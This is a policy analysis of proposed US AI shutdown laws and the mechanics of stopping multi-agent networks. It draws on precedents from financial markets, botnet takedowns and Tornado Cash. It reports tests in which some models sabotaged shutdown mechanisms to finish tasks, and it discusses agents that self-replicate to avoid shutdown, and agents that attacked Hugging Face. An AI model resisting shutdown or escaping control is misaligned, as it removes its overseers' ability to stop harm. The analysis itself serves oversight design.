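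The verifiers would assess how well the developer manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. They would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, which is much firmer access than METR's investigators had at OpenAI. They would report at least every six months, and if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The developer would still choose its verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient, but a verifier could lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe.

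The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this roughly as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill could therefore cover the main model in the Hugging Face attack, but officials would have to show a far greater danger than H.R. 9917 requires.

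| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A court, at the state's request |
| Main condition | A covered incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is imminent | A developer has violated the law |
| Models not yet released | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Length of an order | No limit stated | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | For the court to decide |
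| Status in December 2026 | Before Congress | Before Congress | Vetoed in 2024 |

An order under the FRONTIER Act would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output, which could make it harder for a company to bring back the same model under another name. The government would also have to justify a long shutdown repeatedly because of the time limits. But a company usually could not challenge the initial order in court, so it might have to wait up to 45 days. H.R. 9917 would let it go to court immediately.

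The public would have a small role. Anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the new office. The office would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review those from the public.

The two bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company that received an order from Homeland Security could argue that the order should have come from Commerce.

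**Limits on state law.** The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could still enforce consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws against companies that use AI. The three restricted areas do not include a duty to maintain a shutdown switch, so California might still be able to revive that part of SB 1047.

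The technology industry wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, argued that conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses. His argument is weaker for the California and New York laws on advanced AI, which mainly bind large developers. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should build on the strongest state protections.

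Trahan moved towards Butler's position in November, when she outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further.

### Is a kill switch worth having?

Supporters say H.R. 9917 fills an obvious gap. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026) that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model when it malfunctions or escapes control. Lieu wants the government to have clear authority and process for ordering a shutdown.

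Events in 2026 give them some support. In June, Anthropic switched off two models the same evening, so a leading company could already do this for a hosted service. In July, more than five hours passed between the alert about OpenAI's agents and the first steps to stop them. A duty to prepare could be useful even if the Secretary never issued an order.

But H.R. 9917 would probably not have authorised the June order, because the government was worried that people would misuse Fable 5, and misuse isn't one of the four incidents. The FRONTIER Act might have applied if officials could have shown that the misuse posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

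Thierer doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He is probably right about attacks like the one on Hugging Face. His objection is weaker against the duty to maintain a switch, because a company could use the switch without waiting for the government.

He also fears a false baseline of safety, where companies meet the government's standard and stop trying to do better. This is a real risk because the bill requires a shutdown switch but no practice runs. CISA could reduce that risk by making companies demonstrate, perhaps twice a year, how long a shutdown takes.

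Thierer's warning about China is less persuasive. He compares H.R. 9917 to US drone rules, which required years of approvals while China came to dominate the market. The bill requires no approval before a company releases a model, and a shutdown switch should be affordable for a company that earns $500 million a year from AI. The bill could also cover Chinese companies that met its thresholds, though the US government might struggle to collect a fine from them.

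Thierer's concern about abuse deserves more weight. He worries that officials could use a shutdown power against speech, and a proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed in 2010 partly because of that concern, according to Reason. Under H.R. 9917, a minor act of concealment could be enough to start the process, and the Secretary who issued an order would also hear the first appeal. The Secretary could also identify individual users as a risk, including for breaking a company's terms of service, though it is unclear from the bill whether the company would then have to suspend them.

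Supporters can point to the requirement that orders be proportionate, the report to Congress and the right to go to court. Those protections would be stronger if orders expired unless the Secretary renewed them, and if the public could read the reasons for them. The FRONTIER Act already provides for both in its final orders, though the published reasons may be redacted.

In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, written for the Governance Institute of Australia, Popovski objects that a "big red button" draws attention away from the organisations that deploy agents. He proposes that boards approve a statement of what each agent may decide, give each agent only the access it needs, and keep a kill switch as the last resort.

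That is good advice for the company whose purchasing agent exceeded its spending limit. It would help less with a fault in a model that thousands of operators use, since none of them can repair the model. It also depends on the operator wanting to prevent the harm, and a retailer that profits from its pricing agent may not. The bill would leave operators' existing duties in place, so Congress doesn't have to choose between the two approaches.

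### The bill's chances

On 26 November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The proposed shutdown power would have influential supporters in Congress. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November, and Moran became a co-chair of a new bipartisan group on AI safety. According to Lau and colleagues, the incoming Democratic majorities will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

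President Trump could still veto the bill. Before the elections, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

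## Stopping every part of a network

The shutdown order proposed in H.R. 9917 would go to one company. A network of agents usually depends on several companies, and each can stop only the part it controls.

Suppose an orchestrator has assigned 40 agents to restock a shoe retailer's shops. The agents ask suppliers for quotes, reserve stock and place orders. A manager discovers that they have been ordering 100 cartons of shoes instead of 100 pairs. She wants to stop everything, including work the agents have already passed to suppliers.

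### Seven places to stop the agents

| Where | Who controls it | What stops | What can keep running | What else may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The developer or cloud company that runs the model | New decisions by agents that use the model | Orders already sent, and agents that switch to another model | Other customers' agents |
| User account | The company that provides the account, and the retailer | The retailer's use of that service | Agents on other accounts | The retailer's other tools on the same account |
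| Credentials | Whoever issued them, such as a supplier | Access to the service that issued them | Access to other services | Other software that shares the credentials |
| Orchestrator | The retailer | New assignments | The 40 agents | Orders that need several agents to finish them |
| Host | A cloud company, or the owner of the computer | Programs on that computer | Copies on other computers | Unrelated programs, and records not yet saved |
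| Payment system | A bank or payments firm | New payments | Orders on credit, and anything free | Wages and bills paid from the same account |
| Network connection | An internet provider, or the retailer's own staff | Messages to and from the agents' computer | Programs on that computer, and work at suppliers | Monitoring and remote stop commands |

Shutting off the model service stops agents from deciding on their next step, but it doesn't stop work that no longer needs decisions. If an agent has set up a weekly order on a supplier's website, the website will keep placing that order even after the model is shut off.

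The retailer may not be able to shut down the model anyway. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava explains that companies can't shut down AI that runs on somebody else's computers. Some therefore ask their suppliers for a contractual right to stop it.

Cutting the network connection can make things worse, because the manager can no longer see what the agents are doing or send them a stop command, and the agents may carry on when the connection returns. TechTarget's guide to kill switches recommends designing agents to enter a locked or limited mode if they lose contact with the system that controls them.

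The retailer should probably revoke the credentials first, since that stops new orders at suppliers even if the agents keep running. It can then stop the orchestrator and the agents, and ask suppliers to hold anything they haven't shipped. It shouldn't delete the agents' accounts yet, because it needs the records to find the wrong orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests marking an agent's identity as suspended or retired, so that revoking its access doesn't erase the evidence of what it did.

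### Agents that outlive the orchestrator

If the manager stops only the orchestrator, the 40 agents are orphaned, meaning they still have their instructions and credentials but nothing supervises them. Reid and colleagues recommend having an orchestrator send its agents a shutdown message when it stops. This won't work if the orchestrator crashes before sending it, so they also suggest giving each agent a time limit and capping how many agents can run at once.

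The software used to build agents may not stop them reliably. Khan (2026) tested the stop controls in several agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that in those tests, some work continued after a cancellation or timeout, and some actions ran again.

Zhu and Wang also explain that cancelling a task through MCP or A2A, the two agent protocols described earlier, is only a request. The other system can confirm that it has received the request while the work goes on. This makes sense for a supplier that has already loaded a lorry, but the manager can't treat the confirmation as proof that the order has stopped.

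Agents may also obstruct a shutdown. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task, occasionally even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The rate varied greatly with the model and the wording. These results are a good reason to follow TechTarget's advice to keep the kill switch outside any software the agent can change, though they don't support its claim that an agent able to ignore a kill switch will do so.

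### How many actions get through

Each of the 40 agents acts twice a minute, so together they take 80 actions a minute. Suppose their credentials are valid for 60 minutes, and the orchestrator renewed them all just before the manager stopped it. The agents could then take up to 4,800 further actions:

40 agents × 2 actions a minute × 60 minutes = 4,800 actions

If the credentials had an average of 30 minutes left, the figure would be 2,400. If the agents can renew their own credentials, it has no upper limit.

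Credentials that expire sooner help, but faster agents can still take more actions before expiry. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proposes limiting how many operations each credential allows, so that the total no longer depends on speed. The table compares the options for agents that act twice a minute and agents that act 20 times a minute.

| Rule for each credential | Further actions at 2 a minute | Further actions at 20 a minute |
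|---|---|---|
| Valid for 60 minutes | Up to 4,800 | Up to 48,000 |
| Valid for 5 minutes | Up to 400 | Up to 4,000 |
| Valid for 10 actions | Up to 400 | Up to 400 |
| Checked for revocation before every action | Almost none | Almost none |

Checking before every action works best, provided revocations reach the suppliers' systems quickly. With a ten-second delay, about 13 actions get through at the slower speed and 133 at the faster one. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* warns that analyses that treat revocation as instantaneous underestimate the damage during this delay.

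The checks also need a rule for when the checking service is offline. Blocking every action would halt the retailer's restocking during an outage, while allowing them all would remove the protection when the retailer might need it. A reasonable compromise is to let agents keep reading stock levels but not place orders.

A valid credential doesn't prove that an action is still allowed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that another agent may already have used up the permitted amount. For example, the retailer may want only 100 more pairs of shoes, and two agents may both see that nobody has ordered them. If each orders 100, the retailer gets 200. The system therefore has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in a single step, before either agent can order.

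### Checking that everything has stopped

The manager has now revoked the credentials, and the screen shows no agents running. But one supplier's system accepted a reservation at 11.59 and will turn it into an order at 12.05. The system doesn't need to check the agent's credentials again, so revoking them won't stop the order.

Zhu and Wang describe a similar case and conclude that each service receiving the agents' work must block unwanted actions itself. In their software tests, an action scheduled earlier still went through when they only cancelled the task (two runs) or only withdrew the authority behind it (one run). It did not go through when they withdrew the authority and also blocked the action at the receiving end (two runs). These few runs used the researchers' own software and no real suppliers, so they show how the method works but not how reliable it would be in a real network.

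Zhu and Wang would have the system report that everything has stopped, that something is still running, or that nobody can tell. If a supplier doesn't reply, the system should report that nobody can tell, no matter how long it has waited. That would frustrate the manager, but it's better than a success message that only confirms her own computers have stopped.

There may be good reason to keep an agent running if it serves more than one company. Suppose a delivery company's agent books lorries for both the shoe retailer and a pharmacy. If the retailer's stop command shuts down every agent that has worked on its orders, the pharmacy loses its deliveries.

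*VERA* (2026) proposes cancelling the particular permission one party gave another, even across companies, and leaving an agent active if it has another valid permission. Zhu and Wang add that the agent must then switch to the other permission. Otherwise, after the retailer cancels its permission, the agent could keep booking the retailer's lorries and cite the pharmacy's approval as its reason for still being active.

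*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a broader approach. Revoking an agent's authority would cancel every credential derived from it, including those of the agents it had delegated work to. A contract would also settle the legal status of anything an agent attempted after the revocation. If the suppliers had agreed to such a contract, the retailer might not have to pay for an order that an agent placed at 12.10. The approach could work even if the agents didn't obey, as long as the suppliers' systems rejected the cancelled credentials.

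### Restricting agents before shutting them down

The retailer might not need to shut down all 40 agents. It could first limit each order to 100 pairs, then require a person to approve orders, and then restrict the agents to requesting quotes. If the orders were still wrong, it could suspend the agents or shut them down.

Graduated restriction works only if someone knows which part to restrict. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best AI system identified the agent responsible for a failure in only 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were often unsure. A manager with five minutes may therefore have to pause every agent first, then let each one resume once she has ruled it out as the cause.

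The retailer also needs a safe fallback, a simpler way to keep essential work going while the agents are off. For restocking, this could be last month's standing order. The right fallback depends on the task. A heating system may need to hold a moderate temperature, because switching it off in winter could burst the pipes.

For pricing agents, freezing the current price is easy but may be unfair. If the agents have already pushed the shoes up to $118, a freeze keeps shoppers paying $118. A formula based on wholesale costs would be better, if the retailer has prepared one.

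### Choosing the trigger

An automatic switch needs a trigger that somebody thought of beforehand. For this mistake, the retailer could easily have set one to pause any agent that orders more than 500 pairs in a day. But that trigger would not stop an agent that ordered the right number from a supplier using forced labour.

A manual button can deal with unexpected problems, but only if a person notices them. This is a serious weakness with collective drift, which may show up only in margins across the whole market, and no single retailer could set a trigger for that.

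Publishing the exact trigger can also be a mistake. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds for shared resources from participants, so that their agents can't learn to stay just below them. Operators should still know who can halt their agents and how to get them restarted.

TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that measure the response time and check that the credentials stop working. The retailer could run one on a quiet Sunday with harmless test orders. The drill should include at least one supplier, since testing only the retailer's computers would miss the reservation that becomes an order at 12.05.

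### When rollback works

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. The retailer can restore yesterday's stock database in minutes, but that doesn't cancel an order at a supplier. How much it can undo depends on how far each order has gone:

- The retailer can delete an order its agent has drafted but not sent.
- A supplier can cancel an order it has accepted but not shipped, if it agrees or the contract requires it.
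- Once the shoes have shipped, somebody has to send them back and pay for the transport.
- If an agent has told a supplier the retailer's sales forecast, nobody can make the supplier forget it.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* likewise notes that revoking access to information can't take back what somebody has already received. Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before agents' deals become final. An hour's delay on large orders would have let the manager cancel most of that morning's mistakes without asking anybody for a favour.

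The earlier state also has to be safe. If the agents misread pairs as cartons because of an error in a three-week-old file, restoring yesterday's version won't remove the error. An agent's saved memory can cause the same problem. In the AI Village, agents kept looking for an invented contact list partly because they had stored the belief that it existed, so restarting them with the same memory and files could have restarted the search.

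### How financial markets stop trading programs

Trading firms and exchanges have had to stop fast, automated programs for years, and some of their failures are unusually well documented.

On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, a US fund company used a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts tied to a share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

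At 2.45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. This gave some traders time to reconsider and new buyers time to arrive. Futures prices steadied and soon began to recover.

The pause didn't cover individual shares, and some of them briefly traded for a cent or for $100,000. Exchanges and a regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% above or below those just before the crash. They could do this because they had complete records of the trades and rules that bound both buyers and sellers.

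**Knight Capital.** On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a new instruction activated an old, unused function that kept sending orders because it did not register when they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

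Knight's staff tried a rollback and made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running the old function too. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the case as a real-world failure in data governance.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission had adopted a market-access rule in November 2010 that might have prevented much of Knight's loss. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes before those orders reach an exchange. Brokers must control these checks themselves rather than leave them to customers. The rule wasn't enough by itself, since Knight's checks didn't stop the orders. The Commission fined Knight $12 million, making it the first firm punished under the rule.

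**EU kill functions.** Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade with algorithms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders at every exchange. Firms must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Exchanges have their own kill function, which they can use if a firm asks for help or a regulator suspends the firm, but neither function can undo completed trades.

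**Trading halts.** US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges halted trading under these rules four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. They also pause trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly.

A badly chosen halt can add to a panic. In January 2016, China began pausing stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the market and closing it for the day after a 7% fall. Many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and officials then suspended the system.

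### What carries over from markets to agents

The market-access rule carries over best. A retailer can put a spending limit in the system that sends orders to suppliers, where the agents can't change it, and the limit works even if nobody understands why the agents have gone wrong. The EU's rule is also a good model. Applied to the 40 agents, it would require the retailer to be able to cancel every open order at once and to know which agent had placed each one. The identifiers and signed records described earlier would help the retailer trace those orders.

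The halts are harder to copy. An exchange is a central venue with known members, and it can refuse a member's orders or close altogether. Its members trade standard products and have agreed to rules for cancelling trades. The shoe retailer's agents deal with dozens of suppliers, each with its own website, contracts and delivery times, and nobody can close all of them for 15 minutes.

An online marketplace comes closest to an exchange. Reid and colleagues imagine one that monitors prices and automatically suspends pricing agents whose increases match too closely. It can do this because every seller uses its system, but it may have little reason to bring prices down if it earns a share of each sale. Sellers whose agents are suspended could also keep charging the higher price on their own websites.

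Trouble is also easier to define in stock markets. A 7% fall in a share index is quick to calculate, while a harmful change among shopping agents might show up as slightly worse advice to millions of people. Reid and colleagues give one case where a halt or delay might help. If millions of consumers' agents all switch to the cheapest energy company and it then raises its price, they may all switch again. A delay of a day or two before each switch would slow this cycle and cost most households very little.

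### Agents with no central switch

Some agents have no company behind them that can turn them off. They fall into four groups, though one agent can belong to several.

A developer can stop offering an open-weight model for download, but neither a recall nor an order under H.R. 9917 would stop the copies people already run at home.

An agent such as OpenClaw may run on a home computer but use a model on a company's servers. The company can then cut off the agent's access to the model, although the owner may be able to connect another one. If the model also runs on the home computer, officials have to go through the owner, the internet provider or the services the agent uses.

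If a pricing firm moves its agent to a host in a country that won't enforce an EU order, the authority can still act against the agent's customers in the EU, as it could with the Texan screening agent. But a scam agent's only contact with the EU may be through its victims, so the authority would have to ask foreign police for help or get phone companies and banks to block it.

**Software nobody controls.** Reid and colleagues discuss the possibility that an agent could copy itself, obtain its own computing power and avoid shutdown. Its operator might lose control of the copies, and nobody else would have the authority to stop them everywhere. The paper suggests limiting how much computing power and money an agent can use, and not giving this much freedom to models that can copy themselves. Both precautions have to be in place before the agent escapes.

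The remaining points of control are often the services the agent uses. An agent on a hidden computer can't order shoes if suppliers reject its credentials and banks reject its payments. It can still send messages and publish text, and it may be able to use stolen accounts, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### What botnet takedowns show

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Botnets are a useful precedent because police have had to stop their software on huge numbers of private machines.

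In April 2011, a US court let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a botnet that had infected more than two million computers. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the replacement servers, they sent it a command to stop running Coreflood. But the program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the servers had to keep sending the command until the owners removed Coreflood.

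In August 2023, the FBI and foreign partners went further with the Qakbot malware, which had infected over 700,000 computers, including more than 200,000 in the United States. They redirected its traffic to servers they controlled and sent the infected computers a program that uninstalled Qakbot. But the operation hadn't removed the people who wrote the software, and criminals were distributing a new version by December.

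US courts can authorise such operations even when nobody knows where all the computers are. Since 2016, a federal rule has let one judge issue a warrant for remote searches in hacking cases where the damaged computers are in five or more judicial districts. In the winter of 2023–24, the FBI again used court authority to remove malicious software from hundreds of US routers that Chinese state hackers had taken over.

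These methods could work on a network whose agents all get instructions from the same server. Police could seize the server and send a stop command, if the agents would accept it. A network without a central server is harder to stop, but not necessarily impossible. In 2014, police and security companies disrupted GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that passed instructions to one another, by using weaknesses in how the computers communicated.

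Agents that merely use the same model can't be stopped this way, because they don't take instructions from a common source. Their owners are also likely to resist. Someone with an infected computer is a victim and will usually be glad to have the malware removed, but someone who has chosen to run a pricing agent will want to keep it, may reinstall it the same afternoon, and can object that it is legal. A judge who would readily approve the removal of criminal software might refuse to let police delete a lawful program from thousands of private computers just because prices had risen.

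A US warrant also has limited reach abroad. The Qakbot operation depended on help from Germany, France, the Netherlands and other countries. Governments readily cooperate against malware that steals from their citizens, but they may disagree about whether an AI agent is harmful.

### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain. It pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. This protects users' privacy, but it also helps criminals hide stolen money. In 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, partly because North Korean hackers had used it.

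The service runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove some of them. No host could switch off these contracts either, because every computer that maintains the blockchain has a copy.

Six users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law let the department block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them, control them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

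The ruling is about one law and doesn't give ownerless software a general right to keep running. The court left it to Congress to decide whether to write a broader law. Still, the ruling suggests that officials who want to stop an ownerless agent shouldn't count on a law written for people and their property.

Even a broader law wouldn't have provided a way to shut down the contracts, which kept working throughout the sanctions and remained accessible to anyone with an internet connection. The sanctions had more effect on companies connected to the project. GitHub, which hosts software, took down the project's code, and Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze the funds at the listed addresses. Prosecutors also pursued the people involved, and in August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting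 business but couldn't agree on two other charges.

An AI agent could not become this independent as easily. Smart contracts are small programs, and the people who use them pay for each operation. A capable language model is far too large to run that way at a reasonable cost, so the agent would need powerful computers elsewhere. It might pay for them from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody else could freeze, but the host could still switch them off if somebody could find the host and persuade or compel it to act.

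## Who should hold the power to intervene

Most agents, unlike the Tornado Cash contracts, have a developer, an operator or a host that can stop them. The law still has to settle who may order an agent stopped. The candidates differ in how fast they can act, how much they know, and who can hold them accountable for mistakes.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Reach | Accountability |
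|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes, for a model it hosts | Knows the model but little about each use | Low, since stopping costs it sales | Every agent on its servers | To shareholders, and to courts where a law sets duties |
| Operator | Minutes | Knows the task and the instructions | Low, for the same reason | Its own agents | To customers, trading partners and regulators |
| User | Seconds | Knows what they asked for | Free of the companies, but judges only their own interests | Their own tasks | Bears many of the losses personally |
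| Regulator | Hours to months | Depends on its staff and inspection powers | Free of the companies, but perhaps not of politicians | Companies within its country's reach | To courts and the legislature |
| Court | Days to months | Mostly what the parties tell it | High | Mainly the parties to the case | Public reasons and appeals |
| Independent body | Hours, if it has staff on call | High, if it has access | High, if its funding is secure | Whatever a law or contract gives it | Depends on its charter |
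| International body | Probably weeks | Whatever states share with it | Free of the companies, but not of powerful members | Many countries, if they consent | To member states, and only weakly to the public |

The companies can act fastest, but they see only part of the network and lose money by stopping agents. A court has to explain its decisions, but it starts with the least information. The last two rows are partly guesswork because hardly any such bodies have the power to halt agents yet.

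TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* put the question to lawyers and executives. Mike Litvinenko, the founder of Eximion, wants developers to have their own emergency stop but would give formal authority to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs prefers to leave control with the companies. He thinks that the US government has used regulation to coerce Anthropic, and that policing individual misuse from outside would mean watching everyone's use of AI. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, an executive at EZContacts, trusts neither companies nor governments and wants a new international authority with no financial interest.

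All three are giving opinions, without evidence of how their choices would work. After the June directive, Anthropic called for a fair and transparent process set out in law, which is closest to Litvinenko's position. Ryoji Morii, who founded Insynergy, makes the most useful point in the TechRound article. He says that too small a group could abuse the power, but sharing it among too many people would prevent anyone from using it in time.

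### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose a network of payment agents starts behaving strangely. Halting it for a day would cost businesses $50 million. If the danger is real, the halt would prevent $2 billion of harm. The halt pays if the probability of that harm is above 2.5%:

$50 million ÷ $2 billion = 2.5%

The threshold is low, so most justified halts will look unnecessary afterwards. If the probability is 5% each time, officials who halt 20 such networks will on average prevent one disaster and stop 19 networks that would have caused no harm. The 20 halts cost $1 billion and prevent $2 billion of harm on average, so the officials would be right to order all of them.

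The answer changes with the circumstances. The table values each life at $10 million, roughly in line with the figures US agencies use.

| Circumstances | Cost of the halt | Harm prevented | The halt pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| The halt prevents only half the harm | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| The danger also threatens 200 lives | $50 million | $4 billion | 1.25% |
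| Hospitals depend on the network, and halting it would cost ten lives | $150 million | $2 billion | 7.5% |
| Banks could recover $1.5 billion of the losses later | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |

Many people object to putting a price on a life. An official could list the deaths separately, but would still have to decide how much disruption a 1% risk of 200 deaths justifies. The hospital example is easier to improve, because a safe fallback that keeps the hospitals running returns the threshold to 2.5%.

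Nobody will know the probability precisely. If one expert says 1% and an equally credible one says 10%, the average is 5.5%, which is enough to justify the halt. When the estimate is too low to justify a full day, officials may still be able to justify a shorter halt. Suppose they settle on 2%, and investigators can find out within an hour whether the danger is real. An hour costs about $2.1 million if the losses build up evenly. There is a 2% chance that the halt would have to continue for the rest of the day, so the expected cost is about $3 million, compared with an expected loss of $40 million without a halt. A short pause is therefore worth ordering on much weaker evidence than a long one, provided that somebody uses the time to investigate.

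The risk of irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, because officials can restart a halted network but can't make stolen medical records private again. A halt can also do irreversible damage, for instance by bankrupting a small company that depends on the network.

Pricing agents rarely require intervention this fast. When they add $23 to the price of a pair of shoes, the harm builds slowly, so a regulator or court has time to hear both sides.

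### The developer's conflict of interest

The 2.5% threshold assumes that whoever decides will count everybody's losses. Suppose instead that a developer would bear the whole $50 million cost of the halt but only a tenth of the harm, because the other victims can't sue it. The developer stands to lose $200 million from the harm, so halting is worthwhile for it only if the probability of harm is above 25%. At 10%, it would keep the network running, although the public would be much better off if it stopped.

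A company under commercial pressure has less reason to examine an ambiguous warning closely, even if everyone there is honest. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the company took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. There is no good evidence that money was the reason in either case.

An official may have the opposite bias. If voters would blame her for a disaster but she bears only a tenth of the losses from a halt, her threshold for stopping a network falls to 0.25%, and she will stop networks that should have kept running.

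Liability can make the developer a better judge. If victims could recover half of the $2 billion from the developer, its threshold would fall from 25% to 5%. Liability wouldn't work for a small firm that would go bankrupt long before paying $1 billion, or for harms that courts don't compensate.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US government's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how officials might misuse power over AI. The dispute was over purchasing, so nobody shut Claude down, but the government tried to cut Anthropic off from many of its customers.

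According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using special versions of Claude in March 2025 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

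On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as too dangerous to buy from or as essential.

At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* (2026) repeats the judge's example of how far the President's ban went: the National Endowment for the Arts could no longer use Claude to design its website.

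The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on 9 March the company challenged them in two different courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, DC, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | An adversary | Any person |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
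| Failure to give notice and a hearing first | Unconstitutional | A harmless error |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery, which the government later abandoned. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic right after designating it, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes, however, that Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument.

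The appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion without saying that Lin was wrong. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines a risk more broadly. The majority wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

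Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin had discounted because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

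According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of almost every AI developer, so this reasoning could give officials power over any of them.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a reasonable argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

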